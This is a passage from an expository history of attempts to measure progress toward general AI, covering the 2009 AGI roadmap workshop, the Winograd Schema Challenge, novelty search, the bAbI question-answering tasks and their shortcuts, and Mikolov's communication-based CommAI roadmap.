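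The most systematic attempt to set graded goals began at a workshop at the University of Tennessee in 2009. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the outcome. They wanted a roadmap but could agree on neither a starting point nor a precise destination, so they decided to draw the landscape first. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of a child's development, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and their culture. On this map they placed seven scenarios as milestones. Nilsson's test was the most demanding of them, and three others came from a child's education:

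- **Preschool.** A robot, or a character in a virtual world, spends its time at activity centers for blocks, ball games, conversation and acting. The examiners borrow tests that psychologists use on young children. The idea goes back to Turing's child machine.
- **Reading.** The system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the usual assessments. It starts with picture books, where it has to match the characters in the text to those in the drawings, and ends by criticizing the author's decisions.
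- **High school.** The system attends a real class as a figure on a large screen. It doesn't have to see or hear, because equipment or hidden staff turn whatever happens in the room into symbols. The examiners grade its schoolwork and its approach to problems, survey the other students about it, and might also measure whether the others learn more or less with it there.

The remaining three were learning to play unfamiliar video games, retelling stories and scenes in another form, and making coffee in a stranger's house. The last came from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever do it.

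Adams and colleagues deliberately did not specify an order in which a system should acquire its abilities. Researchers who worked on robots or neural networks tended to start with perception and movement, and those who worked on logic started with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favored one side. Leaving the order open kept the collaboration together, but it also meant that the map included no claim that solving one task helps with the next. Adams and colleagues quote a warning by the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design which meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may be impossible to extend to the rest.

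Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) looked back on the workshop ten years later in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI). Each of the 13 experts had tended to recommend the route that fitted their own research. The disappointed organizers compared human-level AI to the peak of a mountain range, with many ways up and no means of telling which is easiest until somebody reaches the top. Gruetzemacher and Paradice also estimated that AI advances in video games had called nearly 44% of the map into question, and that language models brought the total to arguably more than half. They rightly warned against treating these figures as realistic measures of progress. The video-game scenario required one system that could learn games its makers had never seen, but one of the advances they cite, DeepMind's AlphaStar, was built to play a single game. The children's tests raise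 a similar problem because, as Davis observes, their designers assumed that everyone taking them would share the basic features of human intelligence.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a much smaller test in 2011. It consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what is too big, and the answer is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Nothing else in the sentence changes, so grammar doesn't help choose between the nouns. A person chooses by knowing that a container has to be larger than its contents. Levesque named the challenge after Winograd, who had used such a pair in his own work, and intended it to replace the Turing test without rewarding evasion. A persona like Eugene Goostman's wouldn't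 help a program pass, and a computer can mark the answers.

Such pairs are difficult to write. Levesque gave a bad example, in which women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could answer correctly from word associations, without understanding what happened.

Scientific American reports that about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 to plan a successor to the Turing test with several events, including Levesque's challenge. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the challenge's original 285 examples scored 57.1% in 2018, when guessing would give 50%. In 2019 the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1%, about the human level, after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a particular kind of problem. A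 language model can answer by putting each noun in place of "it" and picking the sentence to which it assigns the higher probability. The billions of words such a model learns from include many sentences about things too big to fit into other things.

It is unclear whether success on the Winograd Schema Challenge amounts to common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes sentences that "seem to require" commonsense knowledge, and the word "defeat" in its title is careful. Two of the authors, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the challenge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues more bluntly that systems could exploit weaknesses in the test without having the human-level intelligence it was supposed to demonstrate. One proposed repair was to make the system also choose an explanation for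 its answer, but that makes good items even harder to write. Explanations in the system's own words would be harder to grade.

The challenge therefore failed as a threshold. It was also a poor measure of how close systems were to passing, because they went from barely better than guessing to roughly human accuracy in about a year, and nothing in the 57.1% result indicated such a jump was near.

### Cognitive synergy

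Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the 2012 roadmap, thought tests of partial progress are so hard to design because of what he called cognitive synergy. He thought a mind needs several kinds of memory and learning, for example for facts, skills and past events. Each kind on its own faces far too many possibilities to search through, and becomes practical only when the others narrow the search. If he is right, a system with three-quarters of the necessary parts may have much less than three-quarters of the ability. Engineers could also build a special-purpose program that does at least as well on any test easy enough for such a system, so the scores would not distinguish an unfinished mind from a special-purpose program.

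In Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to recognize a coffee maker, guess which cupboard holds the coffee, handle a filter and perhaps ask where the mugs are. If it lacks any one of these abilities, it makes no coffee and so does worse than a vending machine.

A similar effect arises without any synergy when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If there are ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*¹⁰. This is about 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 35% when it is 0.9, and 90% when it is 0.99. Researchers who improve every step from 0.5 to 0.7 have made real progress, but the robot still fails more than 97 times in 100. They could see the progress by scoring the steps separately. Goertzel's claim is stronger because he expects the parts to work poorly alone, so separate scores would be low too.

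Researchers can test this theory before they have a complete system. If two kinds of learning really help each other, a system with both should do better than the same system with the connection between them switched off. A few such gains would be some evidence of synergy, and a project that couldn't show any would have little reason to expect a sudden improvement at the end. Without such tests, the theory could excuse any project with nothing to show, because its leaders can always say that the missing part will make the rest work.

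A test made of surprise tasks, like the roadmap's unseen video games, would also address the point about narrow tricks, because nobody can build a special-purpose program for a task they don't know about. This is Cohen's argument for breadth again. It leaves Goertzel's prediction that an unfinished general system would score near zero on the surprise tasks as well. Language models are evidence against that prediction, because they later acquired a wide range of abilities unevenly and by degrees.

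### Deception in a maze

Goertzel worried that a test might miss real progress. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that rewarding apparent progress can prevent success. They worked on evolutionary algorithms, programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, score them, usually by how close they are to the goal, and breed the next generation from the best with small random changes. If the route to the goal runs through candidates that score badly, the program discards them and gets stuck. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and loosens only when he pushes his fingers further in. They call a goal deceptive if getting closer to it, by the chosen measure, leads away from the solution. They expect the problem to be worse for more ambitious goals, because it is harder to say in advance which intermediate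 results deserve a reward.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for doing something new. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to get through a maze in a fixed time. The robot had six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four that worked as a compass toward the goal. A small neural network steered it, and the algorithm's job was to evolve a network that could reach the end. Under one method, a network scored higher the closer to the goal its robot finished. Under the other, its score was

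ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

where *x* is the place where the robot finished and μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest places where other robots had finished, with *k* set to 15. Distances were squared. A robot that stopped in a crowded dead end therefore scored low, even if the goal was just behind the wall, and one that stopped in an empty corridor scored high. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also handed out scores at random. Everything else about the algorithm stayed the same, and a run counted as successful if any robot finished within five units of the goal.

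The medium maze had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, robots had to move well away from the goal before they could reach it. Lehman and Stanley also tried a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space.

| Maze | Reward for novelty | Reward for closeness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
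| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls missing | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than assigning scores at random. (The paper later gives four successes for closeness instead of three, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials on average as rewarding closeness did. It also did better at a harder problem, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its walkers covered 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 for those rewarded for distance.

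Stanley and Lehman have since applied the idea beyond robots. In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley describes a picture of a skull that people had bred on a computer by repeatedly choosing images they found interesting. An algorithm that bred images for their resemblance to the same skull still produced terrible results after 30,000 generations, because the skull's ancestors had not looked like skulls. Stanley calls this story universal and claims that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product." In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman give the example of jazz and blues, which led to rock and roll although nobody was aiming for it.

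The maze experiments support a much weaker claim than this. Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it shows that closeness to a goal can mislead, but not how often it does so in research. In the medium maze, rewarding closeness only slowed the search. The stories about skulls and rock and roll don't show how often this happens either, because they start from a success and trace its ancestors. They leave out the interesting pictures that led to nothing further and the goals that people reached by aiming at them, such as landing on the moon.

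Novelty search also had advantages that a field of research lacks. The maze's outer walls limited where the robots could go, and removing two of them cut novelty search's success rate from 98% to 5%. A successful run in the hard maze took about 35,000 trials on average, which is practical for simulated robots but not for research projects. Lehman and Stanley also had to decide what counted as new, and they chose the place where a robot finishes, which is also what matters for reaching the goal. When they counted two robots as different only if their final distances from the goal differed, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. They acknowledge these limits and write that readers should not conclude that novelty search is better than search with an objective.

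Milestones also differ from the reward in the maze because they don't have to resemble the goal. Someone with a map of the hard maze could reward robots for reaching the far end of the detour, which they must pass through to solve the maze even though it scores badly on closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley agree that a series of well-chosen intermediate goals can get around deception, but they object that nobody knows enough to choose them for ambitious goals. The disagreement among experts in 2009 over which route to take is better evidence for this objection than any maze.

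If they are right, researchers should support work because it is new and interesting, even when it raises no benchmark score. Shieber's prize for original discoveries would have done much the same. In the maze, a formula measured novelty, but Shieber's committee would have had to judge it, and its members might have disagreed as much as the people at the workshop did.

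## 2015: the bAbI question-answering tasks

In 2015 Weston and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory chose twenty question-answering tasks, called the bAbI tasks, as intermediate goals. They claimed that the tasks are prerequisites "for any system that aims to be capable of conversing with a human." Lehman and Stanley doubted that anyone knew enough to choose good intermediate goals for an ambitious project.

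Weston and colleagues modeled the tasks on software tests, so each was meant to check a single skill as simply and as independently of the others as possible. Existing tests did not isolate skills this way. A question from a school science exam might require a system to work out a pronoun, make a deduction and know something about everyday life, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of these it failed to do.

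The questions in the first three tasks are about where people and things are or were, and answering them requires one, two and three facts respectively. Other tasks cover counting, lists, negation, pronouns, time, deduction and relative size. One has questions about colored shapes, much like those Winograd put to SHRDLU, and in another the system must say why a hungry person went to the kitchen.

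### The simulated world

A simulation similar to an old text adventure game generates the stories. It contains people, objects and locations, and tracks where everything is, who is carrying what and who is hungry. People can go somewhere, pick something up, drop it or give it away. Rules block impossible actions, such as picking up an object that somebody else is holding. Each task allows only the actions it needs, so the first uses just "go" and the second adds "get" and "drop".

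The commands "joe go playground", "bob go office" and "joe get football" are enough to generate a story. A small grammar turns them into English and varies the verbs, so that "get" might become "grabbed" or "took". The simulation tracks the football's location, so it can automatically supply the right answer to a question about where the football is. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four people, six locations and three objects.

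Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in a scrambled English that people can't read. These versions control for outside knowledge. A system that relies on an English dictionary or grammar loses its advantage when the words are scrambled, but one that learns everything from the training stories should do about equally well on all three versions. Their reported experiments used ordinary English.

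### Three tasks of rising difficulty

The questions in task 2 require two supporting facts. For example, Mary picks up a football in the kitchen, carries it to the garden, drops it there and returns to the kitchen. Where is the football? To answer "garden", a system has to combine the fact that Mary dropped the football with the fact that she was in the garden when she did. A system that reports the latest location of whoever last held the football will wrongly answer "kitchen".

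Task 16 tests basic induction. In one example, Lily is a swan and is white, Bernhard is green, and Greg is a swan. What color is Greg? The system has to identify what kind of animal Greg is, find another of the same kind, and look up its color. The answer, white, is a reasonable guess but doesn't follow logically from the facts, so the system must also learn that animals of one kind usually share a color in these stories.

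**Path finding (task 19).** The system is told that the kitchen is north of the hallway and that the den is east of the hallway, then asked how to go from the den to the kitchen. Neither statement mentions both rooms, so the system has to work out that the hallway connects them. It must also reverse "east of", because the hallway is west of the den. The answer is "west, north". Twelve two-step routes don't double back, so guessing among them succeeds about 8% of the time.

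### How a memory network finds the football

Weston and two colleagues had introduced the memory network in 2014. It is a neural network that stores each sentence separately and looks up the ones it needs. Take the football question again, in which John is in the playground, John picks up the football and Bob goes to the kitchen. The network answers in four steps:

1. It stores the sentences as memories *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃.
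2. It scores each memory against the question *x* and selects the one with the highest *s*(*x*, *m*ᵢ). This should be the sentence about John picking up the football, because the question is about the football.
3. It scores the memories again, this time against the question and the selected sentence together. John is now relevant, so the sentence that puts him in the playground should win.
4. It scores every word in its vocabulary against the question and both sentences, and answers with the best, "playground".

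The score is *s*(*x*, *y*) = *U*Φ(*x*) · *U*Φ(*y*), where Φ counts the words in a text and *U* contains a list of numbers for each word. The network adds up the lists for the words in each text, multiplies the two totals number by number and sums the products. Training adjusts *U* until the right sentences score highest. Each word has separate lists for its different roles, such as appearing in the question or in a sentence already selected. Additional inputs record which sentence is older so that the network can distinguish John's latest location from an earlier one.

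Some failures follow directly from this design. Adding up the words discards their order, so "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" have the same representation. Two lookups are also too few for a question that needs three facts. Weston and colleagues therefore built an extended version that determines when to stop looking up facts, represents short sequences of words and uses a more flexible scoring function.

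### The first results

Each system had 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions per task, and passed a task if it got at least 95% of the test questions right. Weston and colleagues called both the pass mark and the amount of training data arbitrary. Their baselines included an n-gram classifier, which chooses an answer based on short word sequences in the story, and an LSTM, a neural network that reads the story in order and keeps a running summary.

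| System | Help in training besides the answers | Mean accuracy | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | none | 34% | 0 |
| LSTM | none | 49% | 0 |
| Classifier using existing language tools | supporting facts and outside data | 79% | 11 |
| Original memory network | supporting facts | 75% | 7 |
| Extended memory network | supporting facts | 93% | 16 |

The extended network failed at counting (85%), lists (91%), positional reasoning (65%) and path finding (36%). With more training data it passed the first two, but 10,000 examples were not enough for positional reasoning or path finding. Weston and colleagues suspected that those two tasks required a general search procedure, which the network lacked. The LSTM scored 8% on path finding, about the same as guessing.

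The comparison favors the memory networks because their training data included labels for which sentences mattered, while the LSTM had to learn this from the answers. Weston and colleagues acknowledged that this much supervision is rarely realistic.

The tasks worked as a diagnostic tool. The original memory network scored only 47% on yes-or-no questions, which surprised its designers. They realized that its scoring function couldn't score the question, the supporting fact and the word "yes" jointly. The more flexible function raised the score to 100%. The designers probably wouldn't have found the cause from a single average over many mixed questions.

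### Solving the set with ten times the data

Weston and colleagues set a harder target for future work. They wanted a general method that could solve the tasks from the answers alone, with 1,000 training examples or fewer.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need to identify the supporting facts. Their network doesn't select a single sentence at each step. It gives every sentence *i* a weight *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1, according to how well it matches the question, and blends the sentences in those proportions:

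*o* = Σ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, and then *u*′ = *u* + *o*.

Here *u* represents the question, *c*ᵢ represents the sentence, and *u*′ is the question for the next lookup. Because the weights vary smoothly, training can use the error in the final answer to adjust every earlier step. This weighting is a form of attention, which researchers were already using in machine translation and which is now central to language models. With 1,000 examples per task, the mean error was 12.6%, compared with 6.7% for the memory network that had been given the supporting facts.

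Sukhbaatar and colleagues also varied the number of lookups. On the two-fact task, the error was 62% with one lookup, 15.6% with two and 14% with three. The large drop from one lookup to two is good evidence that the task measured something close to what its designers intended, at least in this kind of network.

In December 2016 Henaff, Weston and colleagues, in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, reported the first system to pass all twenty tasks after training on 10,000 examples of each. Its mean error was 0.5%. The system updates a small set of memory cells as it reads, before it sees the question. If Mary picks up a ball and then goes to the garden, the cell for the ball can change even though the second sentence doesn't mention the ball. The next-best system failed only basic induction, with a 45% error rate. The memory network of 2015 had needed only 100 examples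 to pass that task, because it was given the supporting facts in training. The difficulty of a task therefore depended greatly on how much help a system received in training.

With only 1,000 examples per task, the new network failed 15 of the 20 tasks, according to *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* (2017). The previous best network had failed 11, and the paper's own variant of the new network still failed eight. *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (2016) reports a similar dependence on data, with mean accuracy falling from 96.3% with 10,000 examples to 87.3% with 1,000. The tasks had stopped being a useful test of skill in less than two years, but the networks had not met the original target for learning from few examples.

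Built-in knowledge could replace much of the training data. In *Dynamic Adaptive Network Intelligence*, Searle and Bingham-Walker (2015) reported preliminary results for a program that made no errors on path finding after only 18 training sentences. The program had a few grammatical terms built in and represented each story as a network of connected places, which is already close to a map. These results fit well with Chollet's later argument that engineers can increase a system's skill by adding data or prior knowledge.

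### Shortcuts in the stories

The stories are so regular that the twenty tasks may not require twenty different skills. Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, found that eighteen of the tasks follow one pattern, in which one thing belongs to another. For example, if a football belongs to Mary and Mary belongs to the garden, then the football belongs to the garden. The same kind of chain answers questions about sizes and about which animals are afraid of which. Only positional reasoning and path finding need several kinds of relation at once, and these were the two tasks that the extended memory network could not pass even with 10,000 examples.

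Lee and colleagues turned this pattern into a short calculation. They represent the football, Mary and the garden by lists of numbers *f*, *m* and *g*, each of length 1 when treated as an arrow in space. The two facts become the tables *fm*ᵀ and *mg*ᵀ, and multiplying the tables gives

(*fm*ᵀ)(*mg*ᵀ) = *f*(*m*ᵀ*m*)*g*ᵀ = *fg*ᵀ,

because *m*ᵀ*m* = 1. Mary drops out, and the result records that the football is in the garden. With separate rules for the two exceptions, their hand-built system scored 100% on eighteen tasks and at least 99.5% on the other two.

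The remaining errors came from the data. A few of the official answers about who had given what to whom were wrong. In one induction story, two lions are green and one is yellow. The official answer for the color of a fourth lion is green, although the most recent evidence points to yellow. The language was also unusually easy to analyze. For instance, pronouns always referred to people in the previous sentence.

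Weston and colleagues had said that hand-written solutions would miss the purpose of the tasks, which was to test learning. That is a fair reply to the near-perfect scores, but it doesn't address the finding that the tasks overlap. A system that learns to follow one kind of chain could pass most of them, so a high average score is poor evidence of breadth.

Some networks also did well without information they should have needed. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a variant of the memory network on stories with randomly replaced questions. It still got at least half the answers right on 14 tasks, including 86% on two supporting facts and 100% on agents' motivations. When they instead replaced the stories and kept the original questions, the network scored 91% on size reasoning, compared with 93% when it had both.

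The motivation task shows how this can happen. In one sample, the question after "Yann is hungry" is where he will go, and the question after he goes to the kitchen is why. The last sentence is therefore enough to infer both the question and the answer. The result for two supporting facts is less damaging, because the network may still have combined facts about the one object that mattered. A few other comparisons show very little. On basic induction, the network scored 47% without the question and 48% with it, but because it failed the task even with the question, these scores don't show whether the question was necessary.

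*Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data* (Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon, 2017) tested how features of natural speech affect dialogue systems. It used a related collection of restaurant-booking dialogues, also called bAbI but separate from the twenty question-answering tasks. The researchers added hesitations, restarts and corrections such as "with french oh no spanish food", and named the result bAbI+. An end-to-end memory network trained on 1,000 clean dialogues produced the correct database request in every clean test but in only 28% of the altered ones. Training on altered dialogues raised this to 53%, and using 100,000 of them raised it only to 80.5%. A parser with built-in grammar rules scored 100% on both versions.

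This was not a test of the twenty tasks, but it matters because they were supposed to lead to conversation. People correct themselves in about a fifth of turns in one collection of natural British conversation that Shalyminov and colleagues cite. A network could evidently do perfectly on clean sentences and have learned very little about handling such corrections.

Weston and colleagues wrote that a learner that solves the tasks is "not necessarily close to full reasoning," and that any method that did well should also prove useful on real data. This supports treating the tasks as prerequisites, but not treating the average score as a measure of progress toward conversation.

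### Chatbots that failed the prerequisites

Language models later made the prerequisite claim testable. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov et al., 2024) gave bAbI questions to models that people already used for conversation. When the models were given only the original short story, their median accuracy was 99% on questions with one supporting fact, 64% with two, 38% with three, and 28% on counting. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85% on the two-fact task.

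Taken literally, the claim was therefore wrong, because many systems could hold a conversation before they could reliably track where the football was. The unfamiliar test format probably doesn't explain their errors, since the models answered single-fact questions in the same format almost perfectly. They were also given only instructions and a few examples, while the original systems had 1,000 training questions, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the models could have learned the tasks. Weston and colleagues also made a weaker claim, that a learner that fails one of the tasks will probably fail real tasks requiring the same reasoning, and these results don't contradict it.

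BABILong mainly tests reading over long documents. Kuratov and colleagues scatter the sentences of a bAbI story through the text of a book, up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) long in the published sets. A model must find and combine the relevant sentences. Most models could answer single-fact questions reliably only up to about 4,000 tokens, and the best managed 64,000. With two facts hidden in a book, every model scored below 85%. Kuratov and colleagues concluded that popular models effectively used only 10–20% of the text they could accept. These scores describe models from 2024 and earlier.

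A common remedy is to have a search program retrieve the relevant passages first. This gave about 60% accuracy on single-fact questions, whatever the length of the book, but did worse than guessing on questions that required two or three facts. If Mary takes the milk and then walks to the hallway, a search for "Where is the milk?" can find the sentence about her taking the milk but easily misses the one about her walking to the hallway, which doesn't mention milk. The memory network of 2015 avoided this problem by using the first fact to look for the next.

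Small networks that Kuratov and colleagues trained specifically for these tasks did much better than GPT-4. One had 137 million weights and could answer single-fact questions in texts of up to 50 million tokens. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but also that the ranking is weak evidence of general ability.

Other researchers have tried to make the tasks harder or more varied. Tamari's thesis, *What's my model inside of?* (2023), describes Dyna-bAbI, a successor that tests whether models can combine skills in new ways. The best language models of the time had difficulty with it. Weston and colleagues had hoped for such combined tests from the start.

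By 2025, researchers were also using bAbI to study training methods. In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025) wanted to teach a language model a new skill without making it forget what it already knew. They chose bAbI because its varied tasks require precise reasoning and are easy to evaluate systematically. Their model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights, scored 54.9% before the extra training. One version of the training repeated 1,000 original examples per task, and the other used many more examples with new names and objects. For the same total amount of text, the varied examples worked much better on test stories whose names and objects the model had never seen. Apparently, repeating the original examples had taught the model more about their particular names and objects than about the underlying skills.

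## 2015 to 2017: a roadmap built on communication, and the CommAI tasks

Tomas Mikolov helped design the bAbI tasks, which a system could learn separately. Since 2013 he had also been discussing a different plan with other researchers, in which a machine would master tasks one after another, using what it had learned on the early ones to solve the later ones. He developed the plan with Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni, who were also at Facebook, and they published it as a roadmap on November 25, 2015. The roadmap describes a simulated school for a machine that nobody had built yet, with sample lessons and some conjectures about how the machine would have to work, but it reports no experiments.

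### Communication and learning

Mikolov and colleagues wanted a machine that could learn new concepts through communication about as fast as a person with the same prior knowledge. For example, a machine that had mastered addition should learn subtraction fairly easily, as people do. They required two abilities, communication and learning.

By communication they meant conversation, in which either side can ask for missing information. A machine can answer a question about the density of gold by looking it up. But if a scientist asks where to start with an unfamiliar subject, it should first ask whether she prefers videos or articles and how much mathematics she knows. They most wanted a machine that could tell someone which direction of cancer research is most promising and how that person could contribute. To answer, the machine might have to read many papers, consult experts and guide the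 person over several sessions. They claimed only that people would use language to communicate with the machine, not that it would think in language.

Mikolov and colleagues thought the main flaw of earlier AI research was that it tried to program intelligence largely by hand. A machine that can't learn will also keep repeating its mistakes. The systems of 2015 did learn, but only within limits that people had set. For example, a speech recognizer could adjust itself to recordings, but nobody could make it translate speech just by telling it to, because a programmer had to add the missing parts.

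Each intermediate target was to be a complete system, so even the earliest version would follow orders and learn from the result. If Goertzel was right that the parts work poorly alone, this approach is less risky than building them separately and joining them at the end.

### A school for one pupil

The school resembles an old text adventure game, as the simulation behind bAbI did. The Learner, the system being trained, starts with no knowledge of the world or of English. The Teacher is a program that sets tasks, gives rewards and answers some of the Learner's questions, all from a script the experimenters write. For each task it has a short list of acceptable responses and rewards only an exact match. The Environment is another scripted program, which simulates a grid of cells containing walls, water and objects such as pears and mugs. It carries out a small set of exactly worded commands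 and reports what happened.

The Learner therefore has to translate, in effect, the Teacher's fairly loose English into commands that the Environment accepts. Mikolov and colleagues compared this to how a programming language converts instructions into machine code, and thought a successful Learner could eventually automate programming.

All messages reach the Learner through one input channel, and it replies through one output channel. Short labels identify the sender or the addressee; for example, "@E:" marks a message to the Environment. In the first version of the paper, Mikolov and colleagues described both channels as carrying language, but in a 2016 revision they reduced them to streams of bits. The same two channels could then carry any language or code, or even a picture, without anyone redesigning the machine. The format would also contain no hints about the tasks, unlike a picture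 laid out in rows and columns, which already shows which points are neighbors.

The drawback is a very hard beginning. In the software that Facebook later released, a character takes eight bits, so the command "@E: I move." is 88 bits long. A Learner that sent random bits would produce it about once in 2⁸⁸ (3 × 10²⁶) attempts, and would produce a particular single character about once in 256. The Teacher therefore first rewards the Learner for repeating single characters, then words, and later whole commands.

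The rewards of +1 and −1 come often at first and then become rarer. An advanced Learner would receive one only after carrying out a long plan. An "adult" Learner might receive none, because it would have learned to treat a remark such as "No, don't do this again" as a punishment. The Learner aims to maximize its average reward over time, which favors quick solutions even though every success earns the same reward. Completing a task in ten steps earns 0.1 per step, while completing it in five earns 0.2.

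Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged their debt to Turing's child machine, and Baroni titled a 2016 talk about the project *Nursing Turing's Child*. The group thought Turing differed from them in wanting programmers to write most of the child machine, but they had misapplied his estimate, which was for programming the adult machine directly.

### From gibberish to asking for directions

The sample lessons assume the Learner can already handle strings of characters. In the first, the Teacher tells it to give the Environment the order "I move." The Learner sends gibberish, first addressed to nobody, then to the Teacher, then to the Environment, and earns no reward. Eventually it sends back the Teacher's entire message, which contains a correctly addressed command, so the Environment moves the Learner forward and the Learner receives a reward. On a later attempt, it sends only the command and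 earns the same reward with fewer characters.

A Learner could pass that lesson by copying, without connecting the word "move" to a change in position. In the next lessons, it earns a reward only if the action succeeds. If told to move, turn right and move again, it may send all the right commands and still earn no reward because a barrier blocks the last step.

The orders then become vaguer. When the order is "turn and move", the command "I turn" has no effect, because the Environment needs a direction. The Learner turns left, finds a barrier, and has to turn right before it can move. When the order is to pick an object, it tries the objects it knows until it finds one that is there. Once it has learned the command "I look", it can see that the object is a pear and pick it. It should still remember the slower method, which works in the dark.

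Then the Teacher introduces names for sequences of actions. When given the order "move and move", the Learner gets a reward after taking two steps, and the Teacher adds that this is called "move two times". Later the Teacher gives the order under its new name, and the Learner has to take the two steps again. The next lesson does the same with three steps. A Learner that has picked up the pattern should soon be able to turn left three times, because it already knows how to turn left and what "three times" does to an order.

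The Teacher explains "find an apple" in a similar way. The Learner moves and looks, and sees grass. It moves and looks again, sees an apple and gets its reward, and the Teacher tells it that this is called finding an apple. From this example alone, the phrase could also mean moving and looking exactly twice. The Teacher therefore repeats the lesson with apples at different distances, so that the only meaning left is to keep moving and looking until an apple appears, which a programmer would call an until loop. If obstacles stand in the way, walking straight ahead no longer works, and the Learner needs a better way to search.

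Searching can take a long time, so the Teacher also trains the Learner to ask for help. It tells the Learner to ask how to find an apple. At first the Learner sends the whole instruction to the Environment, which doesn't help. When it sends "how to find an apple" to the Teacher, it gets directions to turn right, move twice and pick the apple, which it follows to earn its reward. In later tasks the Teacher doesn't tell it to ask. The Learner could still find the apple by searching, but asking brings the reward sooner, so a system that maximizes reward over time has a reason to ask without being told.

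Mikolov and colleagues hoped the lessons would have a "snow-balling" effect. Later tasks would be harder but need less coaching, because the Learner would have more skills to combine. They arranged the tasks in levels but didn't fix an order within a level, because which of two tasks is harder depends partly on the Learner. Instead, they would let the Learner go through a level several times and find its own best order.

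The roadmap gives much less detail about its later stages. One advanced task is to find somebody who will trade two apples for a banana. The roadmap then moves on to a trained machine that looks after Alice, an elderly woman living alone. Her son Bob asks it to make sure she gets an hour of exercise a day. The machine finds her a 15-minute yoga video and, when she mentions that she is going out for groceries, suggests a store about 45 minutes' walk there and back. The roadmap includes no lessons that would take a Learner from the trading task to looking after Alice. Mikolov and colleagues argued in the first version that people extend concrete skills to abstract problems by analogy, for example from finding a route through a maze to finding information in a collection of papers. They hoped the Learner would do the same, but the Teacher's script does not provide for it. Gruetzemacher and Paradice,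 who later compared several plans for human-level AI, called this one the only proposed description of the whole training process, but noted that it had no concrete proposals for the more challenging tasks.

### Scoring by speed

A Learner's score is the number of new tasks it completes in a fixed amount of time. There is no separate test phase, so every failed attempt uses up scored time from the beginning. Suppose two Learners each have time for 1,000 attempts. If one needs ten attempts to master a task and the other needs 200, the faster one masters 100 tasks and the slower one five.

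Mikolov and colleagues chose this rule to defeat memorization. A learner that only memorizes can do well on a conventional test if it sees enough training data and the test questions resemble it. They argued that memorization becomes impractical as tasks get harder because it needs exponentially more resources. If the Learner has four basic commands, there are about a million possible sequences of ten commands (4¹⁰), and each additional command multiplies that number by four. A Learner could not keep storing a separate solution for every situation, but the rule "keep moving and looking until an apple appears" is equally short however far away the apple is.

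They wanted to use the school for a public competition whose final tasks would differ considerably from those developers had practiced on. The Teacher might use a new language, the terrain might change, or the Learner might have to buy and sell things without earlier lessons in commerce.

The roadmap gives no measure of how much a new task differs from earlier ones. A Learner can succeed without combining any skills if only the names and places change. If everything changes, its earlier lessons may not help, and the score then measures how fast it learns from nothing. Mikolov and colleagues also suggested timing the Learner with an ordinary clock, so that it couldn't spend hours calculating between moves without penalty. But a faster computer would then raise the score of the same program.

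### A memory for skills

The roadmap doesn't include a design for a Learner, but Mikolov and colleagues thought its key component would be a long-term memory that stores skills as well as facts. Their example is a machine that already knows how to search nearby, pick things up, return home and count to two. If the Teacher asks it to find one apple and two bananas and bring them home, it only needs to learn how to combine these skills into a plan. The Teacher might then call this task "prepare breakfast", and the machine would store it under that name to use in larger plans. This is compositional learning, in which a system stores solutions to parts of a problem and recombines them to solve new problems.

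They argued that existing neural networks could not do this. Several recent networks had an added memory, but it held only the data for the current problem, not the methods the network had learned. Others succeeded because their structure suited one problem. Joulin and Mikolov had themselves built a network with a stack, a kind of memory that returns the most recently stored item first. It learned to repeat a sequence backward but not forward. The stack already reverses the order of items, so the network's success came largely from its design.

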